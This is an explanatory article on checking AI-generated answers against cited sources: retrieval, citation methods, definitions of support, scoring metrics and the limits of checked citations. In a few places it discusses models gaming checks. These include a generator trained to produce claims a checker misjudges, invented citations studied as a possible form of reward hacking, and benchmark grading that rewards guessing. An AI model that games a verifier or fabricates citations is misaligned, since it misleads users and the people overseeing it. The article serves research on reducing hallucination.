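# Checking AI answers against their cited sources: how far it narrows the problem of hallucination

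## How an answer with checked citations is produced

Some AI systems answer questions from a set of documents and attach a citation to each statement. A second program then compares each statement with the cited passage. Companies use this method in customer-support chatbots, summaries of medical documents and web research, mainly to reduce hallucination. A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in the material supplied to the model. A hallucination can therefore be true, as when a model correctly guesses a patient's age that the material does not give.

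Hallucination follows from the way language models write. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one of the likelier ones. It computes these probabilities from numerical weights, which are set by training on a very large body of text and include no list of facts or record of which document each fact came from. The likely next words usually make a true sentence if the training text covered the subject many times, but the model can still produce likely words about a subject the text covered once or never. A question about an obscure drug trial will probably get an answer with a number and a unit, whether or not the number is correct, because answers to such questions usually have that form.

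Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model information to work from besides its weights. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes it as finding the appropriate information and inserting it into the model's prompt. Developers use RAG partly to improve accuracy and partly because a model's training data stops at a certain date and covers only public material, so private or recent information has to be supplied with the question. But a model with the right documents in its prompt can still write from its weights or misread the documents, so developers add citations and a check.

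### An invented example

The following case is an invention. No such drug, trial or patient report exists. A user asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65, and the system finds two passages:

- Passage A: "In a trial of 412 adults (mean age 48), the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg."
- Passage B: "Patients over 65 who took the drug reported dizziness more often than younger patients."

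Doctors measure blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Neither passage answers the question, because passage A reports the right outcome but mostly for the wrong people, and passage B reports a different outcome for the right people.

### From the question to the checked answer

In the first step, retrieval, a search program goes through a collection, such as the web or a company's files, and returns the documents that best match the question. Some search programs count shared words and others compare numerical representations of meaning, but both measure resemblance to the question. In the example, passage B ranks high because it has the words "over 65", though it contains nothing about blood pressure.

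Next the system selects passages by cutting the documents into pieces small enough to cite. OpenAI's guide to citation formatting compares three sizes: the whole document, the block (about a paragraph) and the range of lines. It recommends blocks for most systems, because models cite line numbers less reliably and a pointer to an entire employee handbook gives a reader little help. The size of the passages also affects later checking. If the trial report had given the mean age in a sentence of its own, and the system had stored each sentence separately, a checker that received only the sentence with the 6 mmHg figure could not determine how old the participants were.

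The generator, which is the language model that writes the answer, then receives the question, the passages and an instruction to cite them. In the example it writes two sentences and cites passage A for both:

- "In a trial of 412 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg."
- "The drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65."

A program now splits the answer into claims, which are statements small enough to be supported or unsupported on their own. The simplest rule is to treat each sentence as one claim. The commercial checking service documented in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* follows this rule and counts a partly supported sentence as unsupported. So if the generator had joined its two sentences with "so", the whole sentence would have counted as unsupported, including the supported half. Finer splitting avoids this, but *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026)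 uses whole sentences in its checking system, partly because cutting them into smaller claims introduces mistakes and leaves units that do not match the way people read. For instance, a splitter might reduce the first sentence of the example to "the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg", which omits the trial and so reads as a general statement about the drug. Some sentences contain no claim, such as "Here is what I found", which the Google service does not check.

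Pairing each claim with its passage is easy when every sentence carries a citation, but generators often put a single citation at the end of a paragraph. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for grading AI-written research reports that handles such citations. Its parser finds citations from the report's markup, without using a language model, and applies a citation at the end of a block of text to all the uncited sentences before it. This rule matches common practice, but it also means that a single citation of passage A after the second sentence of the example would cover both sentences.

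Next, a checker takes a claim and a passage and returns a label or a score for support, meaning roughly that a reader who accepts the passage must accept the claim. The checker is either a small model trained to recognise when one text follows from another or a large language model instructed to do the same. Support is the most demanding of several properties of a citation that a program can test. Onweller and colleagues test three separately: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the facts in the claim. The claim about people over 65 would do well on the first two, because Passage A exists and is about this drug and blood pressure.

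The claim about older people should fail the check. With a mean age of 48, some participants could have been over 65, but passage A gives no result for them. The claim about the trial restates what passage A contains, so a working checker accepts it. Neither passage contradicts the claim about older people, and it could well be true. Many checkers return only "supported" or "unsupported", so they give a claim like this the same label as one that the source contradicts. The system of Chu and colleagues distinguishes the two by labelling each pair of answer sentence and source sentence as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

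Once the checker has returned its result, which can be wrong in either direction, the system keeps, repairs, flags or drops the claim. The trial claim stays. For the other claim the choice matters to the user:

- If the system drops it, the remaining answer is accurate, but a user who asked about people over 65 may take the trial as the answer to that question.
- A flag leaves the sentence in place with a warning beside it.
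- A repair rewrites it, ideally as something like "The passages give no blood-pressure result for people over 65."

Repair is probably the most useful of these when it works. Microsoft offers it as a preview feature, and one of its worked examples shows how a rewrite can go slightly wrong. The user asks for the current interest rate, the answer gives 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer, "The interest rate is 4.5%," matches the source's figure but leaves out the date.

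How much a flag helps depends on what it shows. In a pre-registered study with 30 participants, Chu and colleagues found that people caught 27.9% of the contradictions between an answer and its sources when the answer cited whole documents. Marking the supporting sentences did not help (23.4%), but marking the contradicting sentences as well raised the figure to 51.9%.

### Three ways of attaching a citation

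In the example, the generator was assumed to write its own citations. The question-answering systems WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022) already cited their evidence, and developers have since settled on roughly three methods of producing citations.

In the first, the developer tells the generator to write citations inline as it writes the answer. This needs no special machinery, but it depends entirely on the model following instructions. OpenAI's sample prompts, for example, include a rule never to invent source identifiers. Such a rule makes invented identifiers rarer but cannot fully prevent them.

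In the second, constrained decoding, software restricts which tokens the model can write, so any quotation in a citation must be verbatim text from a document. In the third, a program looks for passages that match the finished text.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. Their framework, FullCite, requires every claim to be followed by a document identifier and a verbatim snippet from that document. It enforces this during decoding with a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states by fixed rules. The states are writing a claim, writing a document identifier and writing a snippet. At each step the automaton removes every token that the current state does not allow, so in the snippet state the model can only continue a stretch of text from the cited document.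 If the model reaches a dead end, it restarts the whole answer at a higher temperature (a setting that makes its choices more random), up to three times. After that, the system returns a fixed sentence saying that it cannot answer from the documents.

In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote "culturally responsive learning environments" where the document had "culturally responsible". Constrained decoding rejects that output and starts over because of one word. Yeginbergen and colleagues noticed that such near misses were common and built a more forgiving variant, which lets the model write freely and then replaces any inexact snippet with the most similar passage in the cited document. They call this variant "posthoc", although the model still names the document itself. They also tested a fully post hoc baseline, which writes the answer first and only then searches the documents for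 sentences resembling it.

The tests used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on three sets of questions: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 professional and academic fields). The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for finding the right snippet. F1 combines the share of cited text that is correct with the share of correct text that the model cited.

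| How the citation is attached | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline, by instruction only | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Inline, by instruction only | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Constrained decoding | Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Constrained decoding | Gemma-3-12B | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Snippet corrected afterwards | Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
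| Snippet corrected afterwards | Gemma-3-12B | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Answer first, then search | Gemma-3-12B | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

Constrained decoding beat plain instruction in five of the six comparisons, and correcting the snippet afterwards did slightly better still. The exception was Gemma on BioASQ, where instruction alone scored highest. Searching for a match after the answer was written did best on ASQA and ExpertQA, though a match found that way doesn't show where the model got the claim.

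Constrained decoding has drawbacks. On ASQA, it ended in the fixed refusal for 56.6% of questions, compared with 5.0% on BioASQ. Scores on BioASQ's yes/no questions were also lower, at 63.9 under constraint compared with 81.8 with plain instruction. Yeginbergen and colleagues attributed the higher score to missing citations, since the instructed models cited something for only 35.6% of those questions, compared with 90.4% under constraint. That is a fair reason not to count the higher score as a success in citing, but the constrained answers were still correct less often.

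Constrained decoding guarantees only that the quotation exists. The automaton compares the snippet with the document token by token, but it doesn't compare the snippet with the claim, and in the claim state the model can write anything. It could write "The drug lowers blood pressure in people over 65", name passage A, and accurately quote "the drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg". The automaton would accept this even though the quotation doesn't mention age. The constraint also doesn't make the model cite documents further down the list. On BioASQ, where each question came with five documents, 81.8% of citations went to the first two when the model was only instructed to cite, and 83.9% did under constrained decoding.

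The quotations may support the claims despite the low snippet scores, because a model can find good evidence in a different sentence from the one in the reference data. When the team had GPT-5.4 rate how well each snippet supported its claim, average ratings were high for all the methods. However, only 50 of the rated examples also had human ratings, and the team warns that its automatic measures do not fully capture whether a snippet entails the claim. Because the model writes the claim and snippet together, they are also likely to resemble each other even if the snippet doesn't support the claim.

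### What the providers offer in 2026

The large providers mostly sell citing and checking as separate functions, and a developer who wants the full pipeline has to join them up.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature of the Claude models that provides the same guarantee as constrained decoding in a different way. The service cuts each document into sentences, the model outputs pointers to them, and ordinary software turns the pointers into quoted text. The model never retypes the quotation, so it cannot garble it. When the feature came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Matt Yeung had earlier named this general pattern Deterministic Quoting. According to an Anthropic tutorial, the feature returns no citations to documents or locations outside those supplied. The service does not guarantee that every statement gets a citation, so Anthropic advises developers who extract a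 list of values from a document to check that each value has at least one.

OpenAI's web search tool includes inline links in its answers by default, each with the page's title and the link's position in the text. Developers can also request the complete list of pages consulted, which is often longer. xAI returns similar data for its Grok models, and Microsoft also has a search tool with inline citations. Readers can use these citations to find the sources. OpenAI's formatting guide lists validation before the answer reaches the user as part of a citation system, but the steps it explains end with extracting the citations from the text.

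Google's checking service takes an answer and up to 200 reference texts and returns citations for each claim, along with a score between 0 and 1 that roughly tracks the share of claims supported. It can also score each claim separately. Google says the service responds in under half a second, which is fast enough to check every chatbot reply. Microsoft's groundedness detection labels text as grounded or ungrounded and, in a slower mode, explains why.

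*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a coarser tool. The tool gives the whole response one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the question, and the developer decides whether to block a low-scoring response or only report the score. Blocking the blood-pressure answer would remove both sentences, including the good one. In the tool's default tier, anything absent from the source lowers the score, even a reasonable inference. A newer tier allows for responses that contain reasoning, but AWS does not say how far that allowance goes. Someone could describe the claim about people over 65 as reasoning from the trial, and it is hard to tell from the documentation what score it would get.

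A cited passage can be real without supporting the claim it is cited for, as in one of the sample results that Google Cloud publishes. The answer being checked is about the film *Titanic* and contains the sentence "It was released in 1997." One of the two reference texts gives the release date, but the sample output cites the other, which describes the ship and its sinking in 1912 and gives no release date. The answer as a whole scores 0.99. The mismatch may just be an error in the documentation.

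## What it means for a passage to support a claim

A checker's verdict is clear only if it rests on a clear definition of support. The usual starting point is a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google Research, 2021). Under this test, a statement is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) when an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s is the statement. The definition doesn't require the reader to be certain and leaves open how confident they must be.

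AIS allows a short step of reasoning from the passage to the claim. In its main example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to November 1968. A reader can properly say "According to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out", although the paragraph doesn't give his age.

In a conversation, the system would probably answer "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is and what time the answer refers to. The full definition therefore applies the test to the statement's explicature, a rewording that keeps its meaning but can be understood on its own. The definition has four conditions: the system supplies a passage, the statement makes sense in its context, the explicature is a declarative sentence that a reader can understand given only the date, and the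 reader agrees with the "according to" sentence.

Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to apply the test strictly. Misleading wording, missing context and even slight changes of detail counted as failures. Before seeing the source, annotators had to decide whether they understood the statement, because seeing the source makes it easy to fill gaps in the answer. Across four datasets, pairs of annotators agreed on attribution 88% to 92% of the time. They agreed less often with two of the paper's authors, who were stricter with ambiguous cases.

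### Support and entailment

Small checkers learn a related notion called textual entailment. In natural language inference (NLI), a program labels a pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if someone who takes the premise as true would conclude that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if they would conclude that it is false, and "neutral" otherwise. When the premise is the passage and the hypothesis is the claim, entailment is close to support, and researchers often treat the two as the same.

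AIS and NLI differ in how they handle context. An NLI model compares two pieces of text exactly as it receives them, so it has no explicature of "He was 25 years old", a version that can be understood without context, unless another program writes one. Dates cause a similar problem. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was attributable in 2021 to a paragraph that puts his death in 2001, but it would not have been in 2010. AIS specifies a time at which a statement is interpreted, while an NLI model has no date to use unless the input includes one.

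The two can also differ in how much of the source they consider. One sentence may entail a claim that the next takes back, for instance by adding that the effect disappeared after a month. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, call this an undercutter and don't expect their own repairs to fix it. An NLI model given only the first sentence will correctly report entailment, but nobody who had read both sentences would affirm the claim with "According to this source, ..." in front of it.

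A passage supports a claim if a reader who takes each in its own context and accepts the passage must accept the claim because of it. It is not enough that the reader already believes the claim for other reasons.

### Existence, topic, support and truth

Onweller and colleagues test whether a source exists, is on topic and supports the claim. Truth is a fourth property. The cited pages in the table are made up, and each has one more of these properties than the page above it.

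| Claim | Cited page | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968. | A page about the population of a Chinese city | The source exists | It is off topic |
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968. | A list of the musicians on the album, with no date | The source exists and is on topic | It doesn't support the claim |
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in July 2006. | A page that misprints the release date as July 2006 | The source exists, is on topic and supports the claim | The claim is false |

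The first three properties build on each other, since a page has to exist to be on topic and has to be on topic to support anything. Truth is independent of them. For example, the claim in the first two rows is true even though its citation is bad. False sources are a separate problem from lack of support, so Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures, and the human annotators in *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for testing RAG systems, judged support from the supplied text alone.

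A program can judge a claim correctly and still cite evidence that doesn't establish it. Dey and Collomosse measured this in fact-checking programs, which researchers usually score only on whether the verdict is correct. On one dataset, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct verdict for 67.4% of claims, but when its verdict was "supports", the evidence it cited entailed the claim only 29.7% of the time. A natural language inference (NLI) model judged entailment, so the 29.7% figure includes that model's mistakes. The faults Dey and Collomosse list include evidence about the wrong person, evidence about the right event with the wrong date, and "patchwork", where each document matches one detail of the claim but the documents don't describe the same event.

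### Scoring a whole answer

To compare systems, researchers need a way to score an answer with many sentences and citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE with two such scores, citation recall and citation precision. Both use an NLI model, written φ(premise, hypothesis), which returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Let the answer have sentences s₁ to sₙ, and let Cᵢ be the set of passages that sentence sᵢ cites.

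Citation recall measures whether the cited passages, taken together, support the sentence:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here "concat" joins the passages into one text. Testing them together matters when no single passage supports the claim, as when the claim compares the populations of two cities and each figure is in a different document.

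Citation precision looks for superfluous citations. A citation c in Cᵢ is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c,\, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}),\, s_i) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average recall of its sentences, and its precision is the average precision of its citations.

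An example from Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki (2025), in *CiteVerifier*, supplies material for a short calculation. Document 1 gives the population of Liuzhou as 3,758,700, document 2 gives that of Liaoyang as 2,057,200, and document 3 places Liuzhou near the Liu River. Suppose a system writes these three sentences:

| Sentence | Documents cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
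| Liuzhou is near the Liu River. | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Liuzhou has 3,758,700 people, more than Liaoyang, which has 2,057,200. | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Both cities have more than two million people. | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second sentence would still be supported without document 3, so that citation scores 0. Dropping document 1 or 2 would leave a population figure without a source, so both of those score 1. The third sentence is true, but document 1 covers only one of the cities. Recall is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 67%, and precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5, or 60%.

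The removal test can fail when two cited documents give the same information. Suppose the second sentence also cited a fourth document that repeats Liuzhou's population. Removing either document 1 or document 4 alone would leave the sentence supported, so ALCE would count both as irrelevant, although the sentence needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, that their NLI model can't recognise partial support. In their human evaluation, people agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's "irrelevant" labels.

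The joint test is also a choice, and two 2025 competitions at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations for search systems, used different rules. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) requires every cited document to support the whole sentence by itself, so the second sentence would fail. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) checks only the first cited document and gives half a point for partial support. The same sentence would probably earn half a point there, because document 1 covers one of its two figures.

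An answer can score high on both of ALCE's measures, citation recall and citation precision, without being useful. Gao and colleagues tested responses that consisted of the first two sentences of the top search result, with a citation to that result. These responses scored 98.7% on both measures but contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

### What entailment leaves out

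Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that entailment is a poor proxy for citation quality. In one of their examples, an answer about Newton's first law includes the sentence "It establishes the concept of inertia" and cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the sentence, so an entailment-based measure gives the citation full marks. Because the measure examines only the passages that the answer cites, it cannot take account of a more credible physics source among the retrieved passages, or give credit to a partly supportive citation when nothing better was available. ALCE also tests the sentence alone, without working out what "It" refers to.

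Another complaint is that some sentences need no citation because they repeat the user's question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences in the answer. Human annotators traced 87.0% of sentences to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% to the model's memory and 0.6% to the question. CiteEval rates only the first group. Leaving out a repeated question is sensible, but leaving out facts from memory is harder to defend if the aim is to reduce hallucination. One of the paper's examples is a chemical formula that appears in none of the retrieved passages. None of them could have supported it, which is a reason to warn the user rather than exempt the sentence.

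Xu and colleagues had people rate citations on a scale from 1 to 5 and then compared automatic measures with those ratings. Their own measure correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings of individual sentences, compared with 0.41 for ALCE-style recall. Some of that gap probably comes from the underlying model, since another measure of support that used GPT-4o reached 0.61. The raters' guidelines also emphasised redundancy and credibility, which favours a measure designed around the same qualities. The criticism still holds for anyone who wants to know whether a citation is good, but whether a passage supports a claim is a narrower question that doesn't depend on the strength of the source.

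### Cutting claims out of sentences

The verdict also depends on the exact claim the checker receives, and splitting a sentence into parts can change what those parts mean.

Splitting a claim into parts can remove context and make checking much less accurate. Dey and Collomosse had models break each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence for each part separately. This lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 9B on FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the evidence again against the whole claim raised it to 78.7%. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each small claim came with its own evidence. When every small claim came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset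 and lowered the score on another by nearly 7 points.

A claim can't stand alone until its pronouns are replaced with what they refer to, and sometimes the answer doesn't contain enough information to do that. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore let the model return "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of a claim. That seems better than having the model guess, because if it guessed wrong, the checker would receive a claim that isn't in the answer.

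Splitting can also easily drop hedges and reporting verbs. If "The minister said the road would open in May" becomes "The road opened in May", a source that correctly reports the announcement no longer supports the claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) instructs its splitter to keep such verbs and never to turn a reported intention into an event. But another of its rules splits "A because B" into A and B. If the sentence is "The road closed because the bridge collapsed", a source that mentions both events would support both halves, even if it gave a different reason for the closure. The checker would never test whether the collapse caused the closure. *Distill and Align* identifies such relationships in a separate step before the split.

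He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, take a different approach, which they call claim normalisation. They developed it for citations in scholarly papers, where a single sentence often mixes another study's findings with the writer's own argument. Consider an invented sentence: "Teenagers mostly message people they already know, so schools should allow phones at lunch", with a citation to a survey after "know". A language model rewrites it in three steps:

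1. It keeps only the part that the citation is meant to support, here the finding about teenagers.
2. It rewrites that part from the point of view of the source: "The study finds that teenagers mostly message people they already know."
3. If there are several findings, it joins them with "and" in a single sentence, so that the checker has to consider all of them together.

He and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that searches the cited paper using the original sentence. With 18 classifiers, normalisation and a new search step together raised F1, averaged over the possible labels, by about 10% to 12%. Most of the gain came from finding better evidence, and the wording of the claim made less difference to the final judgment. The test set had only 144 citations, all from library and information science, so the size of the gain may differ for AI answers.

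The first step would remove the recommendation about phones before the check, but the user would still read it in the answer, next to a citation that had passed. A system that normalises claims needs to check what it removes or at least mark it as unsupported.

### Hard cases

Partial support doesn't meet the definition given earlier, because a reader can accept the passage without accepting the whole claim. Many evaluators still use a middle label for it, which covers two different situations. In the TREC RAG competition, the label means that the passage supports some of the information in a sentence. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking statements in peer reviews, it means that the source supports only a qualified or incomplete version of the claim. In the first situation, a system can keep the supported part of the sentence. That doesn't work if, for example, the source reports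 a benefit in children and the claim is about patients in general, because no part of the claim is supported as written.

Totals are hard to compare for the same reason. *InsightRAG* (2026), which evaluates AI-written scientific surveys, counts both partial and full support in its "Supported" rate, while the annotators for *ragR* gave zero to any compound statement with an important unsupported part. The boundary is also hard to apply. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automatic scorer labelled 40 of 100 claims as partially supported in its first run, while two human annotators gave that label to 10 and 3. The scorer had received shortened versions of many passages, but it also applied the definition more strictly than the annotators did.

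Rounding is usually harmless. Anyone who accepts that Liuzhou has 3,758,700 people must accept that it has about 3.8 million, though not that it has more than 3.8 million. A rough figure, however, doesn't support a more exact one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, describe a passage that puts the number of people an Ebola patient typically infects at 1.5 to 2.0. An answer cited it for the claim that the number is 2.0. The passage doesn't support that claim, because it leaves open every value in the range.

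An answer that drops a "may" from its source fails for a similar reason. In another of their cases, a passage suggests that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the answer states that they were. An answer also fails if it restates a correlation as a cause. If a study found more of some side effect among people who took a drug, the drug could be responsible, but so could the illness that led them to take it. Wang and colleagues sum up these cases in the rule that a claim must be no stronger than its evidence in the relation it asserts, its certainty, its scope, its date and its numerical precision. The invented claim about blood pressure in people over 65 breaks the rule on scope.

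The rule doesn't catch every misleading claim, because a claim can also be too weak. If a source shows that a drug causes liver damage, the claim "The drug may cause liver damage" is no stronger than the source, but it would still give a patient the wrong idea. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators could reject it as misleading.

People can make these distinctions fairly consistently. Two annotators who judged the material independently had a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues then gave four language models 198 pairs of claims, each containing a claim the passage supported and a slightly stronger one it didn't. When the models were given an ordinary instruction to judge support, they failed to score the supported claim higher in 47.2% of comparisons. Instructing them to consider the strength of the claim reduced this to 24.5%. These figures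 are not error rates for everyday answers, because ties counted as failures and the team had chosen passages where overstatement was likely.

Common knowledge is the hardest case for a definition of support to settle. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) tells annotators to accept only what they can infer without external knowledge, which would rule out the claim if applied literally. Under AIS, the result depends on what an ordinary reader knows.

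Any definition of support will depend partly on the reader's background knowledge, because nobody can understand a passage without some. A practical approach is to write out the missing step between the passage and the claim as a sentence, then consider whether that sentence would need its own citation. Most readers probably wouldn't need one for "The trilogy consists of these three films", but they would for "Results in 48-year-olds also hold for people over 65".

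## The argument that checking citations makes honesty easier to verify

A developer who wants to know whether a language model is honest has no test that covers every answer it might give. A model is honest, roughly, if its statements match the information it has, including how uncertain that information is. Whether one passage supports one claim is a much smaller question, and people with both texts in front of them can usually settle it. The argument for checked citations is that answering the small question many times removes much of the need to answer the large one:

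1. No test establishes that a model is honest, or right, across all its answers.
2. A person or a program can judge whether a passage supports a claim by reading two visible texts.
3. This judgment is easier than answering the user's question, and it doesn't depend on the generator's motives, meaning whatever its training has disposed it to do.
4. The system can remove the claims that fail.
5. Supported claims are mostly true.

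So a reader can rely on the answer without first establishing that the generator is honest.

### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1 would fail if someone found a way to certify honesty directly, for instance by examining a model's internal computations with a method that also worked on untested kinds of questions. Moon and Varshney (2026) argue in *Containment Verification* that none of the main ways of making a model itself safe, including alignment training and the study of its internals, rests on a property that anyone can formally verify. A developer can still learn a lot about a model's usual behaviour by testing it on a few thousand questions, but those tests don't cover the particular answer a user later gets.

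Premise 2 would fail if careful readers of the same two texts often disagreed, or if the verdict often depended on facts that neither text contains.

Some cases count against the first of Premise 3's two claims, that checking is easier than answering. Suppose a user asks whether a 90-page contract ever allows early termination, and the answer is "No", with a citation to the contract. Checking that answer means reading all 90 pages, which is the same work as answering the question. The premise holds only if such cases are uncommon.

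The second claim, about motives, is true of support itself, because whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on who wrote either text. It may not be true of the checker's mistakes, because a generator whose training favoured answers that pass the check could produce more of the claims that the checker misjudges. Evidence that a checker's error rate rises with such a generator would defeat this part of the argument.

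Premise 4 would fail if removing claims often left a misleading answer, as in the blood-pressure example, where the remaining sentence seems to answer a question about older people. It would also fail in practice if the check removed so many true claims that users switched it off. Premise 5 would fail if the retrieved documents were often wrong or out of date, or if the system tended to pick passages that gave one side of a dispute.

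### Why training doesn't settle the matter

The argument matters more because training doesn't reliably produce models that admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for this.

One is statistical and concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues turn any language model into a classifier that labels a piece of text "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove a lower bound on the model's rate of errors when it writes:

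$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The term err is the share of generated text that contains an error, and err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid texts and random errors. The sets V and E hold the valid and the erroneous texts, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. The last two terms are usually small, because a fact such as a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to produce good calibration. So a pretrained model that can't distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones must also generate wrong ones, even if its training data contained no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

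Generating valid text is in this sense harder than recognising it, but this only weakly supports the premise that checking is easier than answering, because the classifier in the proof judges validity from the model's own probabilities, without a source. On a birthday that the model never saw, the classifier does no better than chance. A citation checker has an easier task because the date is in the cited passage.

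The other reason is how developers grade models after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this grading. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got over three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

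Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the right penalty is t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. The journal version tests this on four leading models with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. Under ordinary grading the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring rule was included in the questions, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty tested.

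Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, nevertheless rejects the view that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. A checker that deletes unsupported claims imposes some of this abstention on a model that may have learned to guess.

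This argument depends on the citations being checked, because asking for them can make a model's output worse. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open-weight models at different stages of training. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 percentage points more in models with further training after pretraining than in models without it. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations.

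### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two early systems tried out most of the argument, with people doing the checking. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the browser's state and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting an extract. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the extracts it had saved.

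WebGPT learned to browse from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest.

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 alone but worse than people.

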